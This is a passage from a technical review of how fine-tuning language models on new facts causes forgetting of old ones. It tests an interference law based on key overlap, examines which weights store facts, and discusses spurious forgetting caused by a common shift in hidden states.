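| Place-like names | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The losses rise in the same order as the similarities. Kaplan and colleagues measured the similarities in the original model, so fine-tuning cannot have produced them. The order of the cosines also held in two smaller repeats, but the probe's order held in only one, so the cosines are the better evidence.

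The choice of answers made almost no difference to the damage. Kaplan and colleagues paired a million place-like names and a million identifiers with real countries, invented country names or random labels. The place-like names caused losses of 38, 38 and 41 points respectively, and the identifiers caused losses of about 4 points each time. The law's proof excludes new facts that share an answer with a held-out fact, but such sharing does not explain the damage, which was just as large with invented answers that no held-out fact has.

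*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) found a larger role for the answer. After a model learned a single text with the keyword "vermilion", it also gave vermilion as the colour of human skin, polluted water and sand. Of the measurements taken before learning, the keyword's probability best predicted how far it would spread. This need not conflict with the finding of Kaplan and colleagues, because they counted a fact as lost whatever wrong answer replaced it, while the 2025 study measured how often one new word appeared in unrelated answers.

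### Has the model run out of room?

A general lack of capacity, one alternative to key overlap as an explanation for forgetting, cannot explain the 39 points lost to place-like names. If new facts displaced old ones because the network had limited room, the damage would grow with the number of new facts, whatever their subjects were called. But a million identifiers did little harm.

A rough count supports this. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that current models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store 3 to 6 billion bits. Choosing one of 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, so a million random answers take 7.6 million bits, at most 0.25% of the total. Even if each fact took 100 bits because the model also had to recognise the name, the new facts would take up only about 3%. Making room for them in a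 full model should not lower its score by 39 points.

Capacity does matter in models that are nearly full. Marek and colleagues trained one small model on 20 tokens of text per parameter and another on 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, penalising changes to each model's predictions on text it had generated itself. The model trained on less text improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the other could not.

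With only a weak penalty, however, all of their models learned the Spanish and forgot a lot of English, even those with spare capacity. Spare capacity therefore does not protect old knowledge unless something in the training objective preserves it, as in the worked example with Milan and Bergadena.

These results may not carry over to Qwen. Most of Marek and colleagues' models had at most 46 million parameters, and the new material was a whole language rather than a list of separate facts. They also inferred spare capacity from a model's size and its loss after pretraining instead of measuring how much information it stored. Qwen 2.5 could have little spare capacity, since its developers trained the series on up to 18 trillion tokens, or about 12,000 per parameter for the 1.5B model. But a model with little spare capacity should also have forgotten more when it learned a million identifiers.

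Room might instead be short in only one part of the key space, if place-like names crowd into the region that real cities occupy and leave the rest empty. This explanation fits the results but is hard to distinguish from the overlap explanation, because crowding in key space means that keys overlap.

### Has the model learned to guess?

The behavioural explanation is that training on unknown facts teaches the model to answer questions without the relevant information, and that it then does the same with other questions. The simplest version predicts equal damage from identifiers and place-like names, since both teach the model to answer questions about things it has never encountered. The difference between 39 and 4 points rules out this version.

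It is still possible that the model learns to guess only when a name resembles those it trained on. Training on Bergadena would then make it start guessing about Milan, while training on Loc_fcfb46ee would make it guess only about other identifiers, which it can recognise from their first few characters. This explanation predicts the graded losses as well as key overlap does.

The wrong answers could help separate the two explanations. If writing new facts interferes with old ones, the model should tend to place Milan in the countries of the invented towns whose keys are closest to Milan's. If the model has only learned to guess, those countries should be no more common among its wrong answers than other countries.

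One result seems at first to favour the behavioural explanation. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answer to every unknown training question with "I don't know", the model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 61.8% both at the early stopping point and at the end of training. With the original answers, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

But the relabelled model also answered fewer questions by the end, 55.6% instead of 58.7%, so its correct answers fell from 36.3% to 34.4% of all test questions, a smaller loss than before. Key overlap can explain this too. When thousands of questions share the answer "I don't know", the model has no separate facts to store, and the push towards that answer also affects some questions it could have answered.

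Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) offer another rival explanation, disrupted attention, in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They found that as a model learned new facts, its attention to the name in the question decreased, and its accuracy fell along with it. *How do language models learn facts?* lists both disrupted attention and damaged key-value pairs as possible causes but does not settle which is responsible.

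### Checking the law against its own numbers

The graded test compares equal numbers of new facts. But the law depends on S, the sum of the squared overlaps, so enough distant facts should do as much damage as a few close ones. Kaplan and colleagues do not check this prediction, but readers can do so using their published figures.

Take the last-layer cosines as the overlaps. For identifiers the average is 0.45, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. A million identifiers therefore give

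√S ≥ √(1,000,000 × 0.45²) = 450

For ten thousand place-like names, no cosine can exceed 1, so

√S ≤ √10,000 = 100

The place-like names caused a drop of 10.3 points and the identifiers a drop of at most 4, although the law predicts more forgetting from the identifiers when the margins, learning rate and number of dimensions are the same.

To see how large the error is, suppose that all the cosines for one kind of name equal their average, that every held-out fact has the same margin, and that each has a single rival answer. The law then predicts a loss equal to the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds c/√S, where c is a constant. Setting c to about 90 reproduces the 10.3 points lost to ten thousand place-like names, and the same value gives the other predictions.

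| New facts | √S | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 identifiers | 45 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 names, two tokens replaced | 58 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 names, one token replaced | 64 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 10,000 place-like names | 71 | 10.3 (fitted) | 10.3 |
| 1,000,000 place-like names | 710 | 45 | 39 |
| 1,000,000 identifiers | 450 | 42 | at most 4 |

Kaplan and colleagues use the law only to rank conditions, so the exact percentages matter little. But the prediction for a million identifiers is at least ten times too high, which puts them in the wrong place in the ranking. The agreement for a million place-like names is weaker evidence than it looks, because a formula with one rival can never predict a loss above 50%.

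The law would get the ranking right only with a different measure of overlap. Let r be the root mean square overlap of the new facts, so that √S = r√M for M new facts. Since √M is ten times larger for the million identifiers than for the ten thousand place-like names, r would have to be more than ten times smaller for the identifiers, but the raw cosines differ only by a factor of 1.6.

### Can a better measure of overlap save it?

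Much of the overlap measured by the raw cosine may cause no lasting damage. If identifiers have an average cosine of 0.45 with real cities, their hidden states must share a component, perhaps one common to all names. Every new fact pushes along this component. Under the law, each push is a separate random disturbance, but in real training the pushes shrink as the model fits the data. Once the model's average prediction for the new names matches the average of their answers, the pushes along the shared component cancel, and more facts of the same kind add almost nothing. The known facts in the training data also limit the damage, because a shift that affects all names alike would make the model get those facts wrong too.

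If the 0.45 comes from a component that all names share, subtracting it leaves place-like names overlapping real cities by 0.26. For the law to rank the two sets correctly, the typical overlap for identifiers must then be below 0.026. Subtracting the shared component leaves 0.55 of each key's squared length, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B has 1,536 dimensions, so if the rest of each key points in a random direction, the typical overlap would be 0.55/√1,536, or 0.014. The million identifiers would then have a √S of 14, compared with 26 for the ten thousand place-like names, and the law would rank them correctly.

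However, real hidden states are less evenly spread. Barman and colleagues' measurements on Qwen2.5-7B imply a typical overlap of 0.24 after subtracting the average. If the same overlap held here, identifiers would keep an overlap of 0.55 × 0.24 = 0.13, five times the limit. Kaplan and colleagues report the average cosine for each kind of name but not how widely the values vary, so we cannot tell from their figures whether this repair works.

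The last layer may also be the wrong place to measure keys. Kaplan and colleagues show that the law keeps its form if several parts of the network store facts and each reads its keys at a different layer. The four kinds of name have the same order of similarity at almost every layer, but the law also needs a tenfold difference. When Kaplan and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a name, every kind of name looked almost identical to real cities in the middle layers, which would make the problem worse.

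The MLP layer's inner activations, which editing methods use as keys, are a more promising place to look. If the nonlinearity raised each overlap to a power, as in Nichani and colleagues' construction, a power of about five would make overlaps of 0.45 and 0.71 differ tenfold. The model is public, so anyone could check this by measuring the overlaps between those activations.

The law also leaves out the shrinking of updates as the model learns a fact, but correcting this would not be enough without a better measure of overlap. For the raw cosines to fit the results, the total push for each identifier would have to be at least 4.5 times smaller than for each place-like name, even if every place-like name had the maximum overlap of 1. That is a big difference for two sets of facts that the model learned equally well.

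Although the prediction failed, place-like names still did far more damage in the experiments than identifiers at the same scale, however one measures their overlap. The evidence that similarity and forgetting are connected is therefore stronger than the evidence for the law's formula using raw cosines.

### Spelling, meaning and single facts

Kaplan and colleagues' tests also don't show which kind of similarity causes the damage, because replacing tokens makes a name less like a city's in both spelling and meaning. A place-like name shares tokens with real names and always ends with the last token of a real place, which is where the researchers read the key.

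Dang and colleagues separated wording from meaning in the questions, but not in the names. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on reasoning tasks about invented people it had not learned about, then tested it on variants of each task about people it had learned about. Accuracy fell by 25.6% on the original tasks, and the table gives the fall on the variants.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
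| Similar wording | 18.8% | 16.6% |
| Different wording | 6.7% | 5.9% |

Changing the wording reduced the damage by about two-thirds, and changing the meaning hardly reduced it at all. If the same is true of names as of questions, training on Bergadena may damage facts about Milan mainly because "Bergadena" is spelled like a city name. To test this, researchers could invent towns whose names share no tokens with real places, and make clear in the training text that they are towns. They could also give medicines names built from pieces of real place names. Comparing the damage from the two sets would show whether spelling or meaning matters more.

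The controlled tests cover a single type of fact and one model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The tests also use invented subjects, which Gekhman and colleagues deliberately avoided. They point out that in practice most new facts concern subjects already in the model's training data, such as the birthplace of a person named there. Such a subject already has a key with features of its own, and its overlap with other keys may be quite different from Bergadena's.

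The tests compare groups of new names and average the loss over all held-out facts, so they show that names closer to real cities do more harm overall, but not whether the model loses the closest cities first. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, looked for such a pattern in individual examples and found almost none. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open model, on each of 85 tasks separately and measured how much worse it then predicted each of about 140,000 documents from its original training data. The correlation between this decline and the similarity of task and document was −0.05 for wording and 0.02 for internal representations.

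Jin and Ren also tried a more direct prediction, multiplying the change in the weights by the document's gradient. This general form of the interference formula gives the exact change in a document's loss when the update is small enough, but its correlation with the measured loss was −0.003. The document itself did predict forgetting. Multiplying one number for each task by one for each document explained more than half of the variation, so some documents were forgotten more than others whatever the model learned.

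That result is hard to explain if damage depends on closeness, but the test was coarse. A document can run to 2,048 tokens and contain many facts, and a task contains many examples, so averaging could hide a strong effect on a few neighbouring facts. Differences in margin might also explain why the model kept forgetting the same documents.

Jin and Ren's test would be more informative if it were run on single facts. For each held-out city, researchers could measure the margin before fine-tuning and add up the squared overlaps with all the new names. If key overlap drives the forgetting, the model should first forget the cities with the largest sums, among those with similar margins. Differences in scale could not affect the comparison, because the new facts and the training run would be the same for every city.

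## Does the one-matrix account hold in a full transformer?

The forgetting law treats the network as a single matrix applied to fixed keys. A transformer has dozens of layers with several matrices each, and fine-tuning usually changes all of them. The interference calculation extends to this case, but how much one fact disturbs another depends on more than the similarity of their subjects.

### From keys to gradients

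Let g_j be the gradient of the loss on a new fact j with respect to all the model's weights, written as one long vector, and let g_h be the same for an old fact h. A training step on the new fact changes the weights by −ηg_j. If the step is small, the loss on the old fact changes by

ΔL_h ≈ −η g_h·g_j

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) calls this inner product the gradient similarity. When it is negative, learning the new fact raises the loss on the old one.

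For a linear layer that turns an input k into Wk, the gradient with respect to W is δkᵀ. Here δ is the backpropagated error, meaning the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The inner product of two such matrices is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it splits into two factors:

(δ_h k_hᵀ)·(δ_j k_jᵀ) = (δ_h·δ_j)(k_h·k_j)

The second factor is the key overlap from the single-layer derivation, and the first is the overlap of the errors. Since g_h·g_j runs over all the weights, the contributions of the layers add up:

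ΔL_h ≈ −η Σ_ℓ (δ_hℓ·δ_jℓ)(k_hℓ·k_jℓ)

A large key overlap in one layer therefore doesn't determine whether learning a new fact harms an old one. Suppose two facts have a key overlap of 0.8 and an error overlap of −0.1 in one layer, and a key overlap of 0.2 and an error overlap of 0.5 in another. The layers contribute −0.08 and +0.10, which add up to +0.02, so learning the new fact slightly helps the old one. Each layer also processes every token, so the full sum pairs each token of one question with each token of the other, including any words they share.

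Yang and colleagues found a lot of cancellation when they broke the sum down to single weights. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on questions it had got wrong in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and multiplied each weight's gradient on these questions by its gradient on questions it had got right. The product was positive for about 48% of the weights, meaning they were moving in a direction that helped the questions the model had got right. The positive products summed to +692 and the rest to −1,851, for a total of −1,159.

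The margin is a better quantity to track than the loss, however. In the two-city example with probabilities, the formula predicts that the first step on Bergadena will raise Milan's loss by 0.16, but the loss rises by 0.29 because it gets steeper as Milan's margin shrinks. The same calculation for the margin predicts a fall of 1.33, which is exact because a single matrix's scores are linear in its weights. A deep network's scores are not linear in its weights, so even the margin formula holds only for small steps there.

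### Which weights learn the new facts?

Kaplan and colleagues froze some of Qwen 2.5 1.5B's weights and trained the rest on their mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The table gives the percentage of each kind of fact that the model got right.

| Weights trained | New facts | Known training facts | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention matrix per layer | 0.5–0.6 | 91.2–94.4 | 90.1–92.7 |
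| All attention weights | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Down-projections | 8.6 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
| Gate and up-projections | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| All MLP weights | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All weights | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |

Training only the MLP layers produced almost exactly the same learning and forgetting as full fine-tuning. Training only attention taught the model the question format but almost no new facts, and caused very little forgetting.

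Kaplan and colleagues report that held-out accuracy falls steadily as the model learns more new facts, whichever weights they train, but the runs that trained a single attention matrix don't quite fit this pattern. In two of those runs, the model learned the fewest new facts, yet its held-out accuracy ended at 90.1%, lower than in the runs that trained the down-projections. The model also did worst on the known training facts in those two runs, so it had probably not fully learned the question format.

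In the MLP runs, the model lost between 0.16 and 0.21 points of held-out accuracy for every point it gained on new facts, compared with training attention alone. This loss depended mainly on how much the model learned, and much less on which MLP matrices were trained.

The results of training parts of the MLP layer separately don't fit the one-matrix account well. The gate and up-projections produce the inner vector k, which editing methods treat as the key, and the down-projection multiplies it. If learning a fact mostly meant writing a new value under a fixed key, training only the down-projections should have been enough. But the model learned nearly three times as many facts from training only the gate and up-projections, which change the keys. These have twice as many weights, which may explain part of the difference. Neither run came close to 94%, so ordinary fine-tuning seems to change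 keys and values together.

Kaplan and colleagues write that, in their larger models, training all the attention weights does not prevent forgetting and that only training a single attention matrix does. This is hard to reconcile with the table. They cite the same freezing results, in which training all the attention weights gave the best held-out accuracy of any run with new facts.

The experiment shows that, under these settings, fine-tuning writes new facts mainly through the MLP weights, but it doesn't rule out storing them in attention. This model has over seven times as many MLP weights as attention weights, and Kaplan and colleagues report a single learning rate, so attention might learn more with a higher rate or longer training.

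The experiment also doesn't show where the old facts were stored. Training the MLP layers changes the input to every later attention layer, so the model could lose a fact even if it was stored in frozen attention weights. The attention-only run added almost no new facts, so it was unlikely to overwrite old ones, wherever they were stored.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had already found that the layer where causal tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to where an edit will work best. The study traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and overwrote each one with ROME at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, while the tracing result explained only 1.6%. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well on the facts that tracing placed there.

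ROME almost always succeeded, so there was little variation in its success for tracing to explain. Its average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% must come from that one layer. Still, Hase and colleagues found no useful relationship between tracing results and editing success with other editing methods, models or datasets either. Every layer adds to the same hidden state, so a strong enough addition in one layer can outweigh what another adds. New facts written into MLP layers could override an old fact in the same way, without changing the weights that hold it.

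### When the keys move

Summing over the layers solves part of the fixed-key problem. A change in an early layer alters the keys in later layers, but the backpropagated error at the early layer already includes that effect, so the gradient formula doesn't require fixed keys for one small step. Over thousands of steps, though, both the keys and the errors change. Kaplan and colleagues' multi-layer version of the law still assumes fixed keys in each layer.

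How far the keys move depends on the new facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' runs with identifiers, the hidden states of held-out subjects stopped at a cosine distance of about 0.05, compared with 0.11 in the runs with place-like names. Learning the question format alone accounts for a shift of roughly 0.05. So the assumption of fixed keys fails most in the runs with the most forgetting.

If training changes the matrix by ΔW and an old fact's key by Δk, the memory's output changes by

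(W + ΔW)(k + Δk) − Wk = ΔW k + W Δk + ΔW Δk

The first term is the interference that the forgetting law describes. The second comes from applying the old matrix to a moved key, and the third comes from the changes in the matrix and the key together.

The second term can be large. For example, a memory could store Milan → Italy and Athens → Greece under orthogonal keys of length one, with a score of 2 for each right answer. If Milan's key then turns towards Athens's by a cosine distance of 0.11, Milan's score for Italy falls from 2 to 1.78 and its score for Greece rises from 0 to 0.91. The margin shrinks from 2 to 0.87 although the matrix has not changed. This is close to a worst case, because a random turn in a space of 1,536 dimensions would hardly point towards any particular other key.

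Kaplan and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of pairs of held-out subjects. With place-like names, it changed by about 0.07 on average, up or down. They conclude that the old representations moved relative to each other and did not just shift together. But adding the same vector to every hidden state also changes the angles between them, so this measure can't rule out a common shift.

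At the same time, the average similarity between held-out subjects and the invented towns fell by about 0.09. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the new towns formed their own clusters and pushed nearby old subjects away. That movement may have damaged the old facts, but it also reduced the overlap that lets later training steps harm them. Overlap measured before training therefore tends to overstate interference late in the run.

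### Key, matrix or readout?

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* gives a vocabulary for what such movement does. It describes a hidden state as a sum of feature vectors, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A later part of the network reads a feature by taking the inner product of the hidden state with a readout vector. Training can rotate a feature vector or change its length, and a feature fades when its vector shrinks. The share of space that feature i has to itself is its allocated capacity:

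C_i = (φ_i·φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i·φ_j)²

where φ_i is its feature vector and the sum includes i itself. A feature orthogonal to all others has a capacity of 1. If there are two features of length one and their overlap is 0.6, each has a capacity of 0.74. If one of them then fades to half its length, its capacity drops to 0.41, because the other feature now drowns out more of its signal.

Later layers cannot recover capacity lost in this way. But a feature can also keep its capacity while the readout vector stops pointing in the right direction. Adjusting the readout can in principle repair this misalignment, though it may not be enough when many features are crowded together.

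Applied to the fact about Milan, this separates three kinds of damage:

- **The key:** the features that distinguish Milan from Turin fade or turn towards each other. If the two keys become identical, no matrix can return different answers for them.
- **The stored matrix:** Milan's key is intact, but the matrix now returns the wrong value for it. This is the damage in the interference formula.
- **The readout:** the matrix still returns the right value, but later layers no longer turn it into "Italy".

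A toy network in the same paper learned five tasks in sequence. Training on a new task barely changed the old feature vectors when the tasks used separate features, but the old features faded and overlapped more when every feature was active in every task and each task needed only some of them. Adding more linear layers made this much worse and caused some forgetting even with separate features. A stack of linear layers can only compute what a single linear layer can, so the extra damage came from depth itself. If the same holds in transformers, calculations based on a single matrix will underestimate the damage.

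The only test on a trained transformer used a small vision model that learned to classify CIFAR-10 images two classes at a time. The overlap between its important features stayed fairly stable while the features faded. New classifiers, built to read the changed features with their original weighting, restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped on the others. The poor recovery on those tasks suggests fading rather than misaligned readouts, but the new classifiers may also have failed because the method for finding the features is only approximate. Stable overlap is not evidence against interference, because a write can damage old facts through overlap that was there from the start.

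Nobody has yet divided the forgetting in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments in this way. The cosine distance they measured shows that the hidden states changed direction, but this can happen when a feature weakens as well as when it rotates. Researchers could test this directly with a method adapted from causal tracing, by inserting Milan's original hidden state at layer 14 into the fine-tuned model. If the model then answered "Italy" again, the damage would be in the key, and if not, it would be in the layers that read the key.

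### Can similarity forecast what a model forgets?

If examples interfere because they are similar, it should be possible to predict which old examples an update will damage. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, tried this with two families of language models, BART0 and FLAN-T5. They corrected one wrong answer at a time and then retested each model on examples from 36 earlier tasks. The models forgot between 1% and 10% of these examples.

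Some of the forgetting looked bizarre. After FLAN-T5 learned the answer to a question about research methods, it stopped recognising that two questions about losing weight were duplicates. The update had lowered the scores of "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78 on the research question, where neither word was a plausible answer. About a tenth of this change carried over to the old example, where the scores fell by 0.26 and 0.40. "Duplicates" had been ahead by only 0.07, so its larger drop flipped the answer.

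Jin and Ren use the same first-order reasoning as the gradient formula to derive what fraction of a score change on a corrected example carries over to another example. If training changes only the output matrix, which turns the final hidden state into scores, this fraction is the overlap of the two examples' final hidden states divided by the overlap of the corrected example's state with itself, exactly as in the one-matrix account.

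The table gives F1 scores for three methods of forecasting forgetting. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The "past frequency" method picks old examples that earlier corrections often damaged, without using the new example. The last method combines past frequency with a separate model trained to predict which pairs will interfere.

| Model and weights trained | Overlap formula | Past frequency | Learned similarity |
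|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, output matrix | 69.6 | 63.0 | 79.3 |
| BART0, all weights | 43.3 | 55.8 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, output matrix | 68.4 | 60.0 | 67.8 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, all weights | 12.7 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, output matrix | 59.0 | 63.6 | 65.9 |

The overlap formula predicted forgetting better than past frequency did in two of the three models when only one matrix changed, but far worse than past frequency when all the weights changed. Overlap in the final layer is evidently a poor predictor of interference through the rest of the network.

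The learned method did better, so the particular pairing of examples matters. But what it learned about pairs carried over poorly to new kinds of task. On those tasks, it scored 50.1, against 46.2 for past frequency, and 34.9 when Jin and Ren removed the frequency information.

In their later study of OLMo-1B, Jin and Ren found a correlation of only 0.06 between gradient similarity and forgetting, although gradients from every layer should in theory predict forgetting better than one layer's keys. This was barely above the near-zero correlations for similarity in wording and internal representations. Their predictions were much better when they ignored the content of the examples. After a model had learned a new task, they measured its forgetting on 30 old examples, found earlier tasks that had caused a similar pattern of forgetting, and used those tasks to predict forgetting on the remaining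 old examples. In one setting, this method reached an F1 of 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing.

Yang and colleagues' newer test gives stronger support for gradient similarity as a predictor of forgetting. They took the questions that a model had answered correctly and that had negative gradient similarity to the training set, and compared the most negative third with the least negative third. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 1.5B forgot 48.9% of the first group and 1.4% of the second. Forgetting was higher in the first group in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, though for Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions the rates were close, at 12.6% and 11.1%.

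This test used single questions, while Jin and Ren used long documents, which may be why it found a stronger effect. But it doesn't isolate overlap, because Yang and colleagues ranked questions by the raw inner product, which also grows with the old question's own error. A question that the model answers correctly with little confidence has a large error and usually a small margin, so the model would tend to forget it first whatever it learned next. Comparing questions with equal margins would show how much similarity itself contributes to forgetting.

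A gradient measured before training can predict a whole run only if one example's influence on another stays fairly constant. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) treats this constancy as a reasonable hypothesis, citing evidence from Ren and Sutherland that relative influence stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested the limits of such forecasts in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They made small changes to the weights and measured the effect on each old fact's margin. A first-order model built from these measurements predicted the effects of further small changes with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But all five preregistered forecasts of forgetting derived from it failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact took a weight change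 about 18 times larger than any they had checked. The effects also stopped growing in proportion after about ten steps with Adam, so the main experiments used plain gradient descent.

They could identify a set of safe facts. They fine-tuned each model once as a reference and recorded how close each fact's margin came to zero. They also estimated how much the margin could move because its response to weight changes shifted during the run. They then repeated the training with the same data in a different order. Facts whose margin exceeded that estimate made up 31% of those that had survived the reference run, and in 44,976 checks the models never forgot one of them. Most of the other facts survived too, so failing the test is weak evidence that a model will forget a fact. The method also requires a complete training run first, so it tests how repeatable forgetting is rather than predicting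 it from the similarity of facts.

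## Are the lost facts erased or only out of reach?

A model that places Milan in Greece after fine-tuning may still store the link between Milan and Italy in its weights. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) named this possibility spurious forgetting and argues that a fall in performance often reflects a loss of "task alignment" rather than of knowledge.

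Researchers can show that a fact has survived by recovering it with a change that contains no information about it, such as rewording the prompt or applying a correction computed from other facts. Retraining on "Milan is in Italy" would not show that this fact had survived, because the retraining supplies it. Neither would undoing all of the fine-tuning, which restores every fact by definition. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the fact was erased, because another method might still recover it.

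### A collapse that reverses itself

Palit and colleagues produced a clear case of spurious forgetting in a small transformer. They trained it on biographies of 4,000 invented people until it recalled every fact. For each attribute, such as employer or birthplace, they split the possible answers at random into two halves, one for the 2,000 people in group A and the other for the 2,000 in group B. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people, with none of the old ones in the training data.

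When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A collapsed before the model had learned most of the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, then declined slowly. In a version of the transformer with MLP layers, recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, rose to 93% and later fell to 75%. In the main version, which had only attention layers, it fell to 12%.

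The fine-tuning data contained nothing about the people in A, so the facts that came back must have survived the collapse somewhere in the weights.

### Why the old facts move together

Palit and colleagues used their small associative memory to explain the three phases. In this model, one matrix turns a key into a hidden state h and, after normalization, a second matrix W₂ reads out the answer. The keys follow the shared-plus-specific formula, in which any two keys overlap by about α.

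In their interference formula, each of the n new facts pushes an old fact's hidden state against its own error gradient δ_b, in proportion to the overlap of the two keys. Since every overlap is close to α, α can come out of the sum over the new facts:

rate of change of h ≈ −α δ̄, where δ̄ = (1/n) Σ_b δ_b

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction at the same speed. This movement is the common shift.

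The approximation drops the part of each overlap that varies from pair to pair. These parts have random signs and a typical size of about 1/√d, so their combined effect is roughly a typical error divided by √(nd). In the simulations, n and d were both 128 and α was 0.5, so the dropped terms amount to about 1/128 of a typical error, while the common shift is half the mean error. The approximation works as long as the errors do not cancel when averaged. It matched the exact movement to within 16% until the end of the collapse.

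Before fine-tuning, nothing the model has learned about a new person favors either half of the answers, so it spreads its predictions over both. If all the new answers are in B's half, training on each new fact shifts probability from A's half to B's, so these errors add up instead of canceling. The correct answer within B's half differs from fact to fact, so the changes within that half largely cancel.

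When the new answers came from both halves, the old hidden states still moved together, and nearly as far. But the movement favoured neither half, and it shifted the states towards B's answers a tenth as much. The hidden states of old facts can therefore move a long way together without the model forgetting those facts.

The shift hides facts without reordering them. Suppose, for example, that Italy and Spain are in A's half, and Greece and Norway are in B's. Ignoring normalization, a common shift adds the same amounts to every old subject's scores, in this case 5 points each to Greece and Norway.

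| Subject | Italy | Spain | Greece | Norway | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, before | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Italy |
| Milan, after | 5 | 2 | 6 | 5 | Greece |
| Madrid, before | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Spain |
| Madrid, after | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | Norway |

The model now gets both cities wrong, but Milan's score for Italy is still 3 points above its score for Spain, and Madrid's are still the other way round. Subtracting 5 from the scores for Greece and Norway restores both answers without requiring knowledge of either fact.

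Palit and colleagues found this pattern in all three of their controlled models. At the lowest point of the collapse, the right answer usually still ranked first among the answers in A's half.

| Model | Recall of A at the lowest point | Right answer first within A's half |
|---|---|---|
| Associative memory | 17% | 93% |
| Transformer, attention only | 12% | 86% |
| Transformer with MLP layers | 53% | 97% |

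### How normalization withdraws the shift

Normalization gives every hidden state the same length, so the part specific to each fact shrinks as the shift grows. If the specific part has length 1 and the shift is at right angles to it with length 2, the specific part shrinks to 45% of its former size after normalization.

Early in fine-tuning, this shrinking lowers the loss on the new facts because their specific parts still point to wrong answers, and weakening those parts makes the model less confident in its mistakes. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, their specific parts point to the right answers, so the shift now raises the loss by weakening them. Gradient descent then reduces the shift. Old and new facts share the direction of the shift, so the old hidden states move back too.

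Palit and colleagues turn this into an equation for the length s of the common shift. Let σ be the length of the specific part, and assume that s and σ are the same for all the new facts. Then

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts, and γ_ind measures the same for the parts specific to each fact. Both compare the right answer's score with the average score of all answers, weighted by the model's current predicted probabilities. The margin used elsewhere compares it with the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer instead.

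Everything outside the inner bracket is positive, so the shift grows when σγ_sh − sγ_ind is positive and shrinks when it is negative. At the start, s is zero and γ_sh is positive, so the shift grows. Soon the model's predictions for the new facts all lie in B's half, moving further along the shared direction helps little, and γ_sh falls to about zero. The shift keeps growing because γ_ind is still negative, then starts to shrink when γ_ind turns positive. A version without the equal-length assumption reproduced the measured length to within 1% of its range.

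Without normalization, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_sh, which has no term to reverse the shift, and the old facts never came back in the simulations.

The collapse comes first because the model learns shared structure faster than individual facts. A new fact's own error enters its hidden state with weight 1/n, while the average error enters every hidden state with weight α. With 128 new facts and α = 0.5, the average error has 64 times the weight. In the attention-only transformer, changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but the model always recalled 36% to 44% of the new facts at that point. With fewer new facts, the lowest point came later in their learning.

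Recovery is incomplete partly because the force that reverses the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, so some of the shift can remain. W₂ also stores a bias towards the new answers, and normalization does not undo this bias. In the simulations, freezing W₂ raised recovered recall from 56% to 61%.

Meanwhile, the terms that the approximation dropped keep accumulating. In this slow erosion, each old hidden state drifts in its own way, depending on how the specific part of its key overlaps the new keys, and the equation for the drift has no term that pulls it back. When the associative memory gave a wrong answer for a fact in A, the answer was twice as likely to belong to the new fact with the closest key as to a random new fact. This pattern is expected from interference, but nobody has yet looked for it in the wrong answers of a fine-tuned language model.

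### Removing the shift by hand

If the common shift causes the collapse, removing it should bring the old facts back. Palit and colleagues tested this in their transformers. For each fact in A, they recorded how much every answer's score had changed since the start of fine-tuning. They averaged these changes over all the facts about the same attribute, then subtracted the average from each fact's current scores. A single person's employer has almost no influence on an average over 2,000 people, so the correction cannot itself supply that person's answer.

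The subtraction eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. In the transformer with MLP layers, it raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%, and in the attention-only transformer it restored almost all the facts. Applying the average change without the changes specific to each fact also produced a collapse, though a shallower one, followed by a recovery. The shift evidently brings many facts close to failure, and the fact-specific changes then make them fail.

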